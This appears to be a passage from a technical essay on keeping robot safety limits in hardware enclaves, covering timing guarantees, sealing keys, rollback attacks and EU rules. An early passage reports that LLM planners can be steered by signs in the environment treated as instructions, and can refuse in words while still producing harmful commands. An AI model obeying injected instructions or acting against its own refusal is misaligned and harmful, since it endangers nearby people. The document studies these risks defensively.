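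A robot can also cause harm while staying within its force and speed limits, for example by turning on a stove under an empty pan or stopping in front of a fire exit. A range limit helps only if it happens to exclude the stove or the exit. The danger of a movement also depends on the situation. *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (Huang, Karthick V B and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of moving forward, which is safe in an open space but potentially catastrophic near a person or a cliff.

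Someone can lead an AI planner into a harmful task without compromising the motor controller. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents*, a survey of 58 attacks and 61 defences, explain that an attacker may only need to manipulate information the model trusts, for example by putting up a sign in the robot's surroundings that the model treats as an instruction. Huang and colleagues describe another weakness, in which a model refuses a harmful request in words but still produces the commands to carry it out.

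Attackers may not need such tricks, because in the Robocurve test mentioned earlier, GPT-6 Astra nearly always attempted the harmful act when the instruction was openly malicious. A speed limit would slow a stabbing movement but not prevent it.

### Checking what a task means

To prevent these harms, a checker has to assess what the robot is about to do and to whom. *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2026) describes one such checker, SafeGate. It first uses a language model to check the command, the surroundings and the person the robot is serving for hazards. These include physical and psychological harm, tasks beyond the robot's abilities, and dangers that remain after the task, such as an object someone could trip over.

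SafeGate then matches each hazard to a human-written template that lists conditions for preventing it, and applies fixed rules to decide what to do. It rejects the command if a severe hazard cannot be prevented, asks the user a question if critical information is missing, and asks for a new template if none fits. Otherwise it authorises the task.

The templates for an authorised task become a "contract". Some of its conditions must hold throughout the task, some must hold before a particular action, and others stop the robot immediately if they come true. SafeGate checks the plan against the contract before the robot moves and keeps checking as the robot works.

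Obi and colleagues tested the decision stage on 230 written tasks, using GPT-4o as the language model. They compared this stage with two language models working alone and with two earlier systems, SELP and RoboGuard, that check robots' plans against constraints.

| System | Safe tasks accepted | Unsafe tasks accepted |
|---|---|---|
| SafeGate | 92.8% | 0% |
| GPT-4o alone | 51.8% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash alone | 12.0% | 0% |
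| SELP | 85.5% | 26% |
| RoboGuard | 74.7% | 39% |

SafeGate was the only system that blocked every unsafe task without blocking many safe ones. But the benchmark contained only 100 unsafe tasks, so the result is compatible with SafeGate accepting up to about 3% of unsafe tasks. The same researchers created the benchmark and the first set of templates. On ambiguous tasks, where the right response was to ask for more information, SafeGate asked only 28.3% of the time, compared with 91.3% for GPT-4o alone.

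In a simulated home, SafeGate blocked all 30 dangerous tasks, while RoboGuard authorised 28 of them. But every task was dangerous, so a system that refused everything would have scored just as well. Obi and colleagues also ran SafeGate on a real robot and report that its templates and monitoring worked, but they give no success rates. It is therefore unclear how often SafeGate would miss a danger in a real home.

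### Why these checks belong outside the enclave

SafeGate's decision rules might fit in an enclave, but they depend on a list of hazards produced by a language model. If the list omits the only hazard in a task, no rule for rejecting or questioning the task applies, and SafeGate authorises it. The enclave would have to contain the model as well to protect the whole decision.

Putting SafeGate's language model inside the enclave would make the trusted code far larger. Even a small language model with a billion parameters takes up about a gigabyte at one byte per parameter, while the 36 bounds in the basic limit checker take up 144 bytes. There is also no known way to prove that a language model will recognise every dangerous task. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Security of World-Model-Based Embodied AI*, warn that a learned safety checker can be wrong with high confidence, which makes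 a dangerous action appear to have passed a safety check. SafeGate also needs a description of the room and the people in it, which on most robots would come from cameras and software outside the enclave.

Feng and colleagues recommend using checks on meaning together with hardware safeguards. One way to combine them safely is to let the language model that checks meaning tighten the robot's limits but never loosen them. The model could refuse a task or request a lower speed near a child, but the enclave would ignore any request to exceed the stored limit. A mistake by the model would then leave the robot no more dangerous than it would be with the fixed limits alone.

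The enclave could hold some of this knowledge in a simpler form. For example, a robot that changes its own tools could identify each tool by a chip in the handle. The enclave could then apply a lower force limit to a blade than to a sponge without any information about the task. This would not work for a knife without a chip, such as one the robot picks up from a kitchen counter.

### What a cap on force still prevents

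Supporters of simple limits can fairly reply that a force cap limits how hard the robot can press or strike, whatever the planner commands. If the cap works, a robot with rounded surfaces and no tool cannot crush someone's hand, even if an attacker fully controls its AI model. A language model that recognises 99% of dangerous tasks offers no such guarantee. The cap also helps when the robot holds a blade, because less force generally makes a shallower cut.

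The cap has to cover blows as well as steady pressure. Universal Robots describes its force limit as applying to "clamping situations", in which the robot presses someone against something. The company provides separate limits for speed, momentum and power, and for the time and distance the robot needs to stop. To meet the stopping limits, the robot slows down in advance so that it can always stop within the set time and distance. A manufacturer that sealed only the force limit would leave people exposed to blows from a fast-moving arm.

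A force cap also does not prevent harm that comes from something other than the robot's own touch. The robot could drop a 5 kg box on someone's foot without exceeding any limit on its own force or speed. After falling one metre, the box would land with about 49 joules of energy, whereas a blow at the permitted force in the earlier collision example put only about 1.6 joules into a person's chest. A force cap gives no protection against a fire or a blocked exit either, so a household might reduce those risks more by locking the stove and keeping the robot out of the hallway.

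## Whether the enclave can act in time

The enclave also has to apply the limit in time. Suppose an arm is moving at its limit of 0.63 metres per second when an attacker makes it accelerate at 10 metres per second squared. If the enclave checks the speed every millisecond, the arm gains only 0.01 metres per second before the next check, but if the attacker can delay that check by 100 milliseconds, the arm gains about 1 metre per second. In the earlier collision example, the force of the blow to a chest would rise from 280 to about 730 newtons, even though the attacker has changed neither the limit nor the code that enforces it.

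Security engineers call the missing property availability, meaning that a system can do its job when needed. They have traditionally paid more attention to keeping data secret (confidentiality) and unaltered (integrity). In McKelvey School of Engineering's *Zhang lab takes on cyber-physical system hackers*, Ning Zhang, a computer scientist at Washington University in St. Louis, explains that this is because being unable to use a credit card is less serious than having a thief use it. But losing access to the brakes in a car going 80 miles per hour could be fatal.

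### Why most enclaves do not guarantee timing

Intel's SGX protects an enclave's contents from the operating system but still relies on that system to run the enclave. *A Survey of Published Attacks on Intel SGX* explains that the operating system schedules the enclave, moves its memory pages and handles hardware interrupts, and that SGX's threat model excludes denial of service. *Sanctorum* (2018) describes another enclave system that accepts the same weakness, where the operating system can starve or destroy an enclave without learning or altering its data. That is acceptable for an encryption key, because a destroyed key reveals nothing, but destroying an enclave that holds a speed monitor leaves the robot without a speed limit.

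An attacker can also delay an enclave without stopping it. In the *Ringmaster* paper, Habeeb, Chen and colleagues give the example of an operating system that is slow to fetch a missing page of memory, so the enclave responds a little late. They rule out SGX for time-critical work because it depends on the kernel for devices and interrupts, and they doubt SGX will ever guarantee timing.

TrustZone can do better because the hardware can give the secure world its own timer, with an interrupt that Linux cannot block. Janus uses such a timer, but many TrustZone systems do not. According to OP-TEE's documentation, the secure world gives up the processor when an interrupt meant for Linux arrives, and Linux then controls when the trusted code resumes. GlobalPlatform (2025) adds that trusted operating systems usually rely on the main system for storage and networking, so problems there can affect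 the trusted apps. A speed checker written as an ordinary OP-TEE app might therefore have the correct limit but still have to wait for Linux to schedule it.

### How RT-TEE reserves time for critical programs

*RT-TEE* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2022), by a different team from *Governable AI*, describes a TrustZone system that keeps critical programs on schedule after an attacker has taken over Linux. The system needs a protected timer, a clock that software cannot change, and hardware that can block Linux from any device on the chip.

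As in Janus, the timer returns control to the trusted code no matter what the normal world is doing. The trusted code can use the unchangeable clock to measure how much time has really passed.

RT-TEE schedules programs at two levels. A top-level scheduler divides the processor's time between the secure and normal worlds, and a second scheduler in each world chooses which program runs next. The top-level scheduler and the secure world's own scheduler are trusted code. Linux's much more complicated scheduler doesn't need to be trusted, because it can only divide the time that Linux receives.

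A designer can calculate the longest wait in advance. In a simple version of this scheme, the secure world gets Q milliseconds in every period of P milliseconds. The worst case occurs when it gets its share at the very start of one period and the very end of the next, which leaves a gap of

2(P − Q)

If the secure world runs for 2 milliseconds in every 10, the gap between its runs can last 16 milliseconds, and the accelerating arm gains 0.16 metres per second in that time. Running it for 0.2 milliseconds in every 1 uses the same share of the processor but cuts the gap to at most 1.6 milliseconds and the gain to 0.016 metres per second. However, the processor then has to switch between the worlds ten times as often.

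The checker needs access to its sensors as well as processor time. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Demo*, describe two monitors that control access to devices. One examines the address and settings in each request. The other limits how long an untrusted program can occupy a device. Without that limit, a camera could tie up a connection that the joint sensors also use, and an urgent program would have to wait for an unimportant one, a problem engineers call priority inversion.

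The secure world also needs drivers, the programs that operate each device, but full drivers would add a lot of trusted code. A robot tends to send its sensors and motors the same few kinds of request, so RT-TEE records the messages a normal driver sends and replays them when the same request recurs. For less predictable requests, *Real-time Availability in Safety-Critical Cyber-physical Systems* (Zhang, Lou and colleagues, 2024) describes keeping full-featured drivers in a sandbox, a confined area where a flaw can do less damage.

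### A slowed processor and a lost drone

In the 2023 demonstration, the attacker used the processor's power controls to halve the processor's speed while a drone was working out its position. Earlier attacks through these controls caused wrong calculations, but this one only delayed correct ones. With OP-TEE, the position estimate fell behind the drone's movement, and for part of the route the error exceeded 3 metres, enough to steer the drone into machinery. RT-TEE blocked the speed change while critical programs were running, and the error stayed small.

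The demonstration used a simulator and flight data recorded in a machine hall at ETH Zurich, so no real drone crashed. The wider tests of RT-TEE included a real quadcopter, along with a simulated rover and plane. The 3-metre error matters for a limit on working range even without a crash, because a checker that uses an out-of-date position compares the boundary with a place the drone has already left.

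Reserving time for the enclave can also disrupt the software outside it, called the normal world. On Arm microcontrollers, the normal world often keeps time by counting interrupts from a timer, perhaps one every millisecond. If two arrive during a long secure check, the processor records only one, and the normal world's clock falls a millisecond behind. Repeated losses would delay a timeout that lands a drone after it loses radio contact. The trusted code can prevent this by keeping its own count and correcting the normal world's clock after each check.

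### Ringmaster and the use of an untrusted Linux

Systems such as RT-TEE keep critical programs running but offer them few services. A program in the secure world normally has no file system or network connection, and adding either would greatly enlarge the trusted code. Ringmaster lets such a program use Linux for these services without having to wait for it.

The design relies on io_uring, a Linux feature with two queues in shared memory. The enclave puts a request, such as "send this message", in one queue, keeps working, and later checks the other queue for a result. If Linux never responds, the enclave loses the message but still runs on schedule. A trusted scheduler gives Linux and each enclave a fixed budget of processor time, and the enclave has sole control of the devices it needs for safety.

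Habeeb and colleagues tried this on a drone with two computers. An autopilot kept the drone stable, while a Raspberry Pi 4 planned the route and avoided obstacles. Without protection, any program on the Pi could crash the drone by ordering the autopilot to switch off the motors. In the main test, an obstacle came into the laser sensor's view only after the flight had begun. The researchers arranged a near miss, so the drone was not at risk of a real collision. When the attacker killed an unprotected planner, the drone failed to avoid the obstacle. With the planner in an enclave, the researchers could not make the drone "hit" the obstacle, even by crashing Linux.

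For large amounts of data, the enclave was between 0 and 3% slower than an ordinary Linux program. It read files at 937 mebibytes per second, compared with 947 for Linux, and matched Linux's speed over the network. Single requests slowed down more. Reading a small item took 3 microseconds on average instead of 1.6, and the slowest read took 585 microseconds instead of 84. A 585-microsecond read takes up more than half of a 1-millisecond control cycle, so a speed check should never wait for one.

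These results depend on some large assumptions. Habeeb and colleagues exclude physical attacks and trust their own operating system of about 28,000 lines of code. Linux could also slow the enclave by flooding the shared memory with requests, which is an obvious next step for an attacker who can no longer control the schedule. They leave preventing this to other work. Firmware must prevent Linux from changing the processor's clock speed or voltage. The Pi 4, like the rover's board, lacks TrustZone's memory protection hardware, so the prototype had to isolate memory another way.

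RT-TEE covers only the main processor, but many AI models run on a graphics processor (GPU), which usually cannot interrupt a job once it has started. *Secure and Timely GPU Execution in Cyber-physical Systems* (Wang, Wang and Zhang, 2023) describes a system that adds pause points to GPU programs and kills any job that fails to pause. On an NVIDIA Jetson AGX Orin, this increased running times by 15.87% on average. A basic limit checker needs no GPU, but the slowdown would matter if the robot used cameras to detect people and lowered its speed limit near them.

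### What robots in use appear to do

Habeeb and colleagues write that, despite years of research, they had difficulty finding deployed machines that use enclaves to guarantee availability. Most machines with enclaves seem to use them for secure boot or cryptography. This observation doesn't come from a survey, and manufacturers may keep such details private, but it gives buyers reason to be cautious. A robot advertised as having TrustZone may use it only to check a signature at start-up and leave Linux to enforce the speed limit.

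The researchers blame the available tools, since enclaves that are convenient to program depend on Linux for their timing, and those with reliable timing are hard to program. Some newer work tries to offer both. Van Eyck's *Keeping safety-critical programs alive when Linux isn't able to* describes adding a real-time scheduler to OP-TEE so that critical programs keep running through a Linux crash or an attack by someone with administrator rights. *Getting started*, the guide to a similar system called Mr-TEE, also lists a monitor in the secure world that checks whether the Linux kernel is running properly.

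### From detection to standstill

Even a punctual enclave needs time to detect a problem, and the robot needs more time to stop. If the robot moves at speed v, detection takes t seconds and the brakes slow it at a rate a, it travels

d = vt + v²/2a

If a problem takes 0.12 seconds to detect, an arm moving at 1 metre per second travels 12 centimetres before braking starts. If it then decelerates at 5 metres per second squared, it travels another 10 centimetres and stops 0.32 seconds after the problem began. The table compares this case with three others that have the same brakes.

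| Situation | Travel before braking | Braking distance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m/s, detected in 0.12 s | 12 cm | 10 cm | 22 cm |
| 1 m/s, detected in 0.001 s | 0.1 cm | 10 cm | 10.1 cm |
| 2 m/s, detected in 0.12 s | 24 cm | 40 cm | 64 cm |
| 1 m/s at first, accelerating at 5 m/s² until detected in 0.12 s | 15.6 cm | 25.6 cm | 41.2 cm |

The last case is the most realistic attack, because an attacker has no reason to hold the speed steady while the monitor works. The arm reaches 1.6 metres per second, and its stopping distance nearly doubles. Anyone within that distance when the attack starts may be hit. Faster detection would shorten the distance, but in the second case braking alone still takes 10 centimetres.

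### Checking before the command or after the movement

Checking each command before it reaches the motors avoids most of this distance, because the motors never receive a command above the limit. The check delays every command slightly, but the arm does not begin acting on a command until the check finishes.

The two kinds of check also fail differently when an attacker keeps the enclave from running. The robot keeps moving with no limit if a monitor stops, whereas stopping a check that runs before each command blocks new commands, provided the motor drive accepts only commands from the enclave. The drive then needs its own timer, because it may continue at the last approved speed when commands stop arriving. Commands should also expire, or Linux could delay an approved command until a worse moment. If each command is valid for 10 milliseconds, an arm moving at 1 metre per second can travel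 only a centimetre on an old one.

With such a drive, even an enclave that depends on Linux for its timing could enforce a speed limit on an arm that can safely stop. An attacker could halt the arm but not speed it up. Monitors need guaranteed timing, as do robots that have to keep moving to stay safe.

A robot still needs a monitor because it can exceed a limit without receiving a bad command. A drive fault can make a joint move uncontrollably, and a heavy load can pull an arm down faster than the controller commanded. A sensible design checks each command first, then uses the measured speed to detect violations that this check misses.

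### Choosing a safe state

When the enclave detects a violation, it has to put the robot in a safe state. If the commanded speed is too high, slowing the robot is often enough, but the enclave should slow all the joints by the same factor. Suppose the planner commands 1 radian per second at the shoulder and 0.5 at the elbow, and the shoulder's limit is 0.5. Halving both speeds keeps the tool on its planned path at half the speed, whereas reducing only the shoulder's speed takes the tool off that path, and it may hit something.

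Some violations call for a full stop, and the right kind of stop depends on the robot. A fixed arm can brake and then cut its motor power, but if the brakes lock while the arm is pressing someone against a table, that person stays trapped. In that case, the arm should release the pressure first or let someone push it away by hand.

A drone that loses power 10 metres up hits the ground after 1.4 seconds at about 14 metres per second, so a controlled landing is usually far safer. A walking humanoid needs its motors to balance, so it should crouch or sit down before they switch off. If a humanoid 1.6 metres tall toppled from its feet like a uniform rod, its head would hit the floor at about 6.9 metres per second, eleven times the speed limit of the arm in the collision example. A robot carrying a load should hold on to it or put it down, and a gripper that closes with a spring will keep its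 grip without power.

These safer responses require more trusted code. Stopping a fixed arm takes one signal to a drive, but landing a drone takes a controller that can read its motion sensors and correct its motors many times a second. The simple backup controller in the Simplex design serves this purpose. It can run in the enclave, if the enclave has guaranteed processor time, or on a separate processor. The Ringmaster drone used a separate processor, and its autopilot could keep the aircraft stable without the planner. Manufacturers can often build on existing fail-safes. The open-source drone software ArduPilot, for example, includes 11 fail-safe modes.

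### Attackers who trigger a stop on purpose

An attacker who cannot make the robot exceed a limit may try to trigger its response to a violation. If the robot shuts down after one excessive command, malware in Linux can send such a command at a moment the attacker chooses. That could leave a delivery robot blocking a doorway, or bring a drone down where someone is waiting to steal it.

Reducing an excessive command to the limit, rather than shutting the robot down, leaves an attacker much less able to disrupt the robot, because it keeps moving at a permitted speed. A manufacturer can reserve full stops for violations that the enclave measures itself. An attacker who controls Linux can usually stop an arm anyway by sending it no commands, so a shutdown there adds little to what the attacker can do. It adds much more on a drone or a humanoid if the shutdown cuts power, which is another reason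 to give those robots a gentler response.

A robot that stays stopped until a technician arrives is also a burden on its owner, who may want to disable the check after a few false alarms. Quick recovery would reduce that temptation, but ordinary restarts are slow. *Software Availability Protection in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Li, Wang and Zhang, 2025) found that on the Jackal, a small wheeled robot, restarting the control program took 3.56 seconds and rebooting the whole system took 87.3 seconds. When recovery took longer than 0.2 seconds, the robot strayed more than 0.4 metres from its path.

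### Recovering with Gecko

Restarting also leaves the original flaw in place, so the attacker can use it again straight away. Li and colleagues' system, Gecko, tries to solve both problems. Before the robot runs, Gecko divides the control program into compartments, roughly one for each task. After the program starts, but before it receives any outside input, Gecko saves a clean copy of the program's memory.

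When a detector finds an illegal change to memory, Gecko traces the attack to the compartment that received the malicious input and disables that compartment. A simpler substitute takes its place, and Gecko restores the clean copy. Gecko also blocks changes to the sensors' and motors' settings after start-up, so the robot does not spend seconds setting them up again.

Recovery took 15.1 milliseconds on average in simulated drone flights and 35.4 milliseconds for the Jackal's software. At 1 metre per second, a robot would travel 1.5 centimetres during the first recovery time and 3.5 centimetres during the second. Four of the drone's 39 tasks and one of the Jackal's six missed a deadline, each only once. Gecko slowed the drone's tasks by about 8% when there was no attack.

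Li and colleagues also tested a real robot arm that picked up a box and put it down. They planted a flaw in the code that handled the user's instructions, then used it to change the waiting time between two points on the arm's path. The arm slammed into the table, and the force reached 200 newtons, compared with less than 120 in normal operation. With Gecko running, the program's memory was back in its clean state after 8.71 milliseconds, and the arm returned to its starting position. The attack did not change a stored force limit, so an enclave that only protected that number would not have helped, though a working cap of 140 newtons on the measured force might have.

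Returning to the start is not always safe. A drone's clean copy records an altitude of zero, which is badly wrong in mid-flight, and an arm may hit a person on the way back to its first position. The substitute program must handle these cases, and writing a good one requires knowledge of the particular robot. For a drone that had lost its motion sensor, Li and colleagues replayed readings from an earlier flight. The simulated drone finished its mission with an average error of 0.12 metres, but readings from an earlier flight don't reflect gusts of wind during the current one.

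Gecko relies on an uncompromised operating system and attack detector, so it offers no protection once an attacker controls Linux. It is most useful earlier, when the attacker has broken into one program and the robot can still recover without an emergency stop. In that case, the enclave needs to enforce the limits only if recovery fails.

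## Who can change a sealed limit

Even an enclave that applies its limits reliably and on time must accept new ones. An arm may need a lower speed limit when it gets a longer tool or moves from a fenced cell to a shared workbench, and an installer who typed the wrong number must be able to correct it. Every enclave therefore needs an authorised procedure for changing its limits, and anyone allowed to use that procedure can change them without attacking the enclave.

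### How a chip derives a sealing key

Sealing in the strict sense encrypts a limit, so the robot can keep it in ordinary storage, such as a file under Linux. The chip does not store the key but recalculates it whenever the enclave needs it. OP-TEE's *Secure storage* gives the first step for a TrustZone processor:

SSK = HMAC-SHA256(HUK, chip ID ‖ fixed text)

The hardware unique key (HUK) is a secret inside the chip, and the symbol ‖ joins the chip ID and the fixed text end to end. HMAC-SHA256 combines the HUK with the joined string to produce a 256-bit number, the secure storage key (SSK). The same inputs always give the same SSK. A chip with a different HUK gets an unrelated SSK, so a file sealed on one robot can't be unsealed on another. OP-TEE then derives a separate key for each trusted app from the SSK and the app's identifier.

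Intel's SGX ties the sealing key to both the chip and the enclave's identity. According to Intel, each processor's fuses hold a secret that even the company does not know. *Innovative Technology for CPU Based Attestation and Sealing*, Intel's 2013 paper on the scheme, describes two enclave identities. One is a hash of the enclave's exact code and starting data. The other identifies the authority behind the enclave, normally the company that signed it. The developer chooses which one goes into the key.

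If the key depends on the exact code, changing even one instruction in the speed checker produces a different key, so the corrected version cannot open the limit that the old version sealed. Either the old version has to transfer the limit before it is replaced, or a technician has to enter it again. If the key depends on the signer, later versions of the same product can derive it and open the limit after an update. SGX also includes a security version number in this kind of key, so version 5 of a checker can open files that version 4 sealed, but not the reverse.

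If the seal is bound to the manufacturer's signing key rather than to the exact code, an insider with that key could sign a small program that derives the same sealing key and seals a limit of 3 metres per second. The genuine checker would accept the file. Binding the seal to the exact code prevents this forgery, but the insider could still sign a new checker with 3 metres per second built in, which would not need to open the old file. The robot must therefore also control which code may command the motors.

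### Putting an old limit back

Encryption does not show whether a sealed file is the latest version, so an attacker can replace it with an older one. This rollback attack resembles Battering RAM's replay of encrypted memory but needs no extra hardware. Suppose a technician lowers an arm's sealed speed limit from 1.5 metres per second to 0.5 because the owner has removed the fence around it. An attacker in Linux who kept a copy of the old file can restore it, and the enclave will open it because the chip, code and key have not changed. With the 10 kg effective mass from the earlier collision example, the force of a blow to the chest would rise from about 220 to 670 newtons.

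A counter that can only increase prevents the swap. The enclave includes the counter's value in each file it seals. If the old file contains 7, the technician's change raises the counter to 8, and the new file contains 8. If someone then swaps the old file back in, the enclave reads the 7 when the robot next starts and rejects the file. If someone puts the fence back later, the technician can still restore the higher limit by sealing 1.5 in a new file numbered 9.

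Power may fail halfway through a change, so the enclave should write the new file before raising the counter. Raising the counter first could leave the robot with no valid file. The old file stays valid until the counter goes up, so the enclave should confirm the change only after that. If the file is missing or rejected, the robot should use its lowest limit. Otherwise an attacker could restore a looser factory default by deleting the file.

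The counter needs storage that Linux cannot roll back. Many devices use a replay-protected memory block, a part of the flash storage that shares a secret key with the secure world. Each write includes an authentication code and the current value of a write counter, so an attacker cannot record an old write and send it again.

Some robot computers lack this storage. NVIDIA's *Secure Storage* lists support for it on the Jetson AGX Orin series but not on the Orin NX or the Orin Nano, the model that controlled the lunging arm in the electromagnetic pulse experiments. It is not the default even on the AGX Orin. A manufacturer that seals its limits on an Orin Nano must keep the counter somewhere else, such as on a separate security chip.

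Trusted Services' *Secure Storage Service*, documentation for another set of secure-world software, lists other options, including counters on the processor and internal flash memory. Fuses can also serve as a counter, because a blown fuse stays blown, but a chip has a limited number of them. A robot with 64 spare fuses whose limit changes twice a day would use them up in 32 days, so fuses are better suited to counting software versions. A microcontroller with internal flash doesn't need to seal the limit if only its secure world can write to the part of the flash that holds it.

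### Outdated trusted programs on phones

Attackers can roll back code too. After a manufacturer fixes a flaw in a trusted program, the old version still has a valid signature. Someone who controls the main operating system may be able to load it and exploit the flaw.

The best evidence on how often attackers can use old, vulnerable versions of trusted programs comes from phones. In *Spill the TeA*, Busch, Mao and Payer (2024) extracted 35,541 copies of trusted programs from 1,330 firmware releases for 51 phone models and searched them for 37 known flaws. On 29 of the models, the latest firmware still allowed at least one vulnerable old program. The researchers then used old programs to break into two trusted systems on fully updated phones.

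Of the five manufacturers, only Samsung used version counters to block old programs. One trusted operating system, BeanPod, had no place for a version number in its program files. When Samsung blocked a vulnerable program, the update came an average of 99 days after the flaw became public. Removing a program from new firmware did not help, because an attacker could still load a copy from an earlier release.

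Raising a counter can also reveal information, since it suggests that the previous version had a serious flaw. Samsung raised the counter for a copy-protection program on its Galaxy A10 but not on three other models with the same code, where the old version still loaded. Busch and colleagues demonstrated an attack on one of those three, the S10. A robot manufacturer can avoid this problem by raising the counters on all affected models together, or by raising them routinely, as Samsung later did on the S21 and S22.

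These are historical results for phones, and Samsung told the researchers that models after the S22 have rollback protection. But in December 2025, the CCC talk on Xiaomi phones described missing rollback protection as still widespread. Google uses a simpler solution on the Pixel 6 and later models, shipping the trusted programs inside the signed firmware and preventing the phone from loading others while it is running. This would also suit a robot that needs only one or two trusted programs, if the start-up code rejects old firmware.

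### Who should be able to raise a limit

Keys and counters can show that a change came through the authorised route, but someone still has to decide who may use that route. The table compares how well five arrangements resist an insider with the manufacturer's signing keys and an owner who wants the robot to move faster, assuming neither opens the robot.

| Who can change the limit | Can the insider raise it? | Can the owner raise it? | Main drawback |
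|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody after manufacture | Not the number, but perhaps the code that applies it | No | Nobody can adapt it to a new tool or correct a mistake |
| The manufacturer, with one signature | Yes, on any robot | Only with the manufacturer's approval | The manufacturer must judge a workplace it may never have seen |
| The manufacturer and a second person, with two signatures | Only with an accomplice or a second stolen key | Only if both signers agree | Changes take longer |
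| Anyone who turns a switch on the robot | Only with help on site | Yes | People leave the key in the switch |
| The owner, but only downwards | Only if the insider controls the route for raising it | No | Raising it requires a separate route |

A limit fixed at manufacture is most useful as a ceiling above the adjustable limits. The code that applies the limit is hard to make permanent. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, most of whose obligations apply from 11 December 2027, requires manufacturers to supply security updates during a product's support period, as Mayoral-Vilches explains. Most robots will therefore need a way to install new code, and whoever controls that mechanism can use it to bypass the fixed limit.

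If changing a limit requires the manufacturer's signature, the contents of the signed message determine where and how often it can be used. A message that contains only "1.5 metres per second" would work on every robot in the fleet. If it also contains a serial number, a tool and the next counter value, a leaked copy works only on the robot it was meant for, and only once. An insider with the key can still sign a separate message for each robot, but keeping the key in a device that records every signature would make this easier to detect.

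Two signatures protect against a single dishonest insider if the two keys are independent. If each key has a 1% chance of being stolen in a given year, and the thefts are unrelated, the chance that both are stolen that year is 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 10,000. Two keys on the same company network give much less protection, because one breach can expose both. In *Governable AI*, Wang and colleagues use separate offline terminals for signing code and signing limits. Even with this separation, the code-signing key needs at least as much protection as the limit-signing key, because someone who can sign a new rule module doesn't need to forge a rule.

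A key switch on the robot stops remote attackers from changing a limit, including an insider working from another city. It doesn't stop an owner standing next to the robot. It also doesn't help if the key is left in the position that allows changes, as it was at the plant that the Triton malware attacked. A humanoid might also be able to turn the switch on the robot next to it, so the key should not be kept in the switch.

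Letting owners only lower the limit sounds simple, but a permanent reduction would discourage people from making one. An owner who slowed a robot for a school visit would need the manufacturer's approval to return it to normal the next day. The enclave can avoid this by storing two numbers, a ceiling that only an authorised signer can raise and a setting that the owner can move freely below it:

speed limit = min(ceiling, owner's setting)

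If the ceiling is 0.63 metres per second and the limit is set to 0.3, malware on the settings page could raise the limit to 0.63 but no higher, so the ceiling itself must be safe for the people nearby. A lower limit is not safer for every robot, because a drone limited to 5 metres per second cannot fly home against a 6-metre-per-second wind.

A factory would probably do best to combine these arrangements. The manufacturer and the site's safety engineer would both sign the maximum limits for each tool, someone at the robot would turn a switch to install them, and the owner could set anything lower. Most households have no safety engineer to sign, which is a good reason to sell them robots with weaker motors.

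### Muting a forklift's safety system

Designers sometimes allow a robot to relax its own protection. In the warehouse example for NVIDIA's Halos, autonomous forklifts load trailers. A forklift's onboard sensors can wrongly detect the cargo or the trailer walls as obstacles, which makes it move very slowly or stop. Cameras around the building track the forklift and any people nearby. When the forklift is inside the trailer and the loading area is empty, a program on the safety island temporarily mutes the forklift's onboard safety system.

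According to NVIDIA, the protection returns as soon as a worker enters the loading area. It also returns if a separate monitor finds that the cameras have become unreliable, for example because a light has gone out or steam is blocking the view. The system ignores reports that arrive too late. TÜV Rheinland, a German testing company, has inspected the safety concept.

Muting makes sense if the cameras can see the area better than the forklift can. But it also lets the cameras, and the AI that interprets them, switch off a safety function. Someone who could feed a false "area clear" report into the system could switch off the protection without changing any stored limit. Even when everything works, the protection takes time to return. If that took half a second, a person walking at 1.6 metres per second would cover 0.8 metres before it did. A cautious manufacturer could make each permission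 to mute expire within a fraction of a second unless the cameras renew it, and keep a sealed speed limit in force during muting.

### The end of DJI's enforced no-fly zones

In January 2025, the Chinese drone manufacturer DJI relaxed a flight limit across the United States. Its drones previously could not fly in certain zones, such as those around major airports, unless the pilot obtained an unlock from the company. DJI replaced these zones with warnings based on Federal Aviation Administration data. Pilots can dismiss the warnings and take off.

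DJI argued that the operator is responsible for flying legally. The change helps rescue teams that have permission to fly and no time to wait for an unlock, but it also removes a barrier that would have stopped careless pilots who ignore warnings.

An enclave would not have kept the old geofence zones in force, because the company that removed them also signs the software. The people a geofence protects, such as passengers in an approaching aircraft, don't hold a signing key and have no say in the change. If a limit is meant to protect them, either someone other than the manufacturer has to approve its removal or the law has to require the limit.

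### What the EU Machinery Regulation requires

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, 2023/1230, restricts some of these changes from 20 January 2027. Section 1.1.9 of Annex III, on "protection against corruption", requires manufacturers to identify the software and data that are critical for meeting the safety requirements and ensure that they are "adequately protected against accidental or intentional corruption". This would almost certainly include a stored speed limit on which a robot's safety depends. Connecting another device to the machine, directly or remotely, must also not create a hazard.

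The same section requires the machine to collect evidence of any intervention in its software, legitimate or not, and of any change to the software or its configuration. Under section 1.2.1, the log of interventions and safety software versions must cover five years after each upload, so that the manufacturer can show it to an authority on request. An attacker who controls Linux might be able to erase a log stored there, which is a good reason to protect the log with an enclave or a separate chip.

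Under Section 1.2.1, the manufacturer's risk assessment also sets the limits of the safety functions, and neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules where this could create a hazard. The ban explicitly includes the period when a machine is learning. "Operator" here includes people who install, adjust or repair the machine. An installer can presumably still choose a speed within the range the manufacturer has assessed, which would fit the arrangement of a signed ceiling with a lower setting. Where the circumstances and risks call for it, control systems must also withstand "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts from third parties".

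None of these provisions requires an enclave. A manufacturer could try to meet them with a separate safety controller, authenticated access and a protected log. An enclave is another option, but a poorly designed one might not provide adequate protection.

### The draft standard and the 2026 amendment

A European standard, EN 50742, is meant to make these general requirements more specific. IBF Solutions' *Planned standard for protection against corruption* reported in October 2026 that the standard had reached its final vote. It would have manufacturers identify the parts that need protection, estimate how likely an attack is to succeed, and assign each safety function a security level from 0 to 3. The estimate would depend on how exposed the machine is, how capable an attacker might be and how much time they would have.

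According to IBF Solutions, the measures include strong authentication for access to settings such as speed limits, signed software with secure boot, and readable logs. If digital logging is not reasonably possible, physical evidence such as a broken seal can replace it. IBF also lists checksums as a way to detect altered data, although an ordinary checksum failed to protect the Universal Robots arm. Manufacturers can follow the established IEC 62443 series of industrial security standards instead of the draft's own method. IBF mentions no requirement for an enclave.

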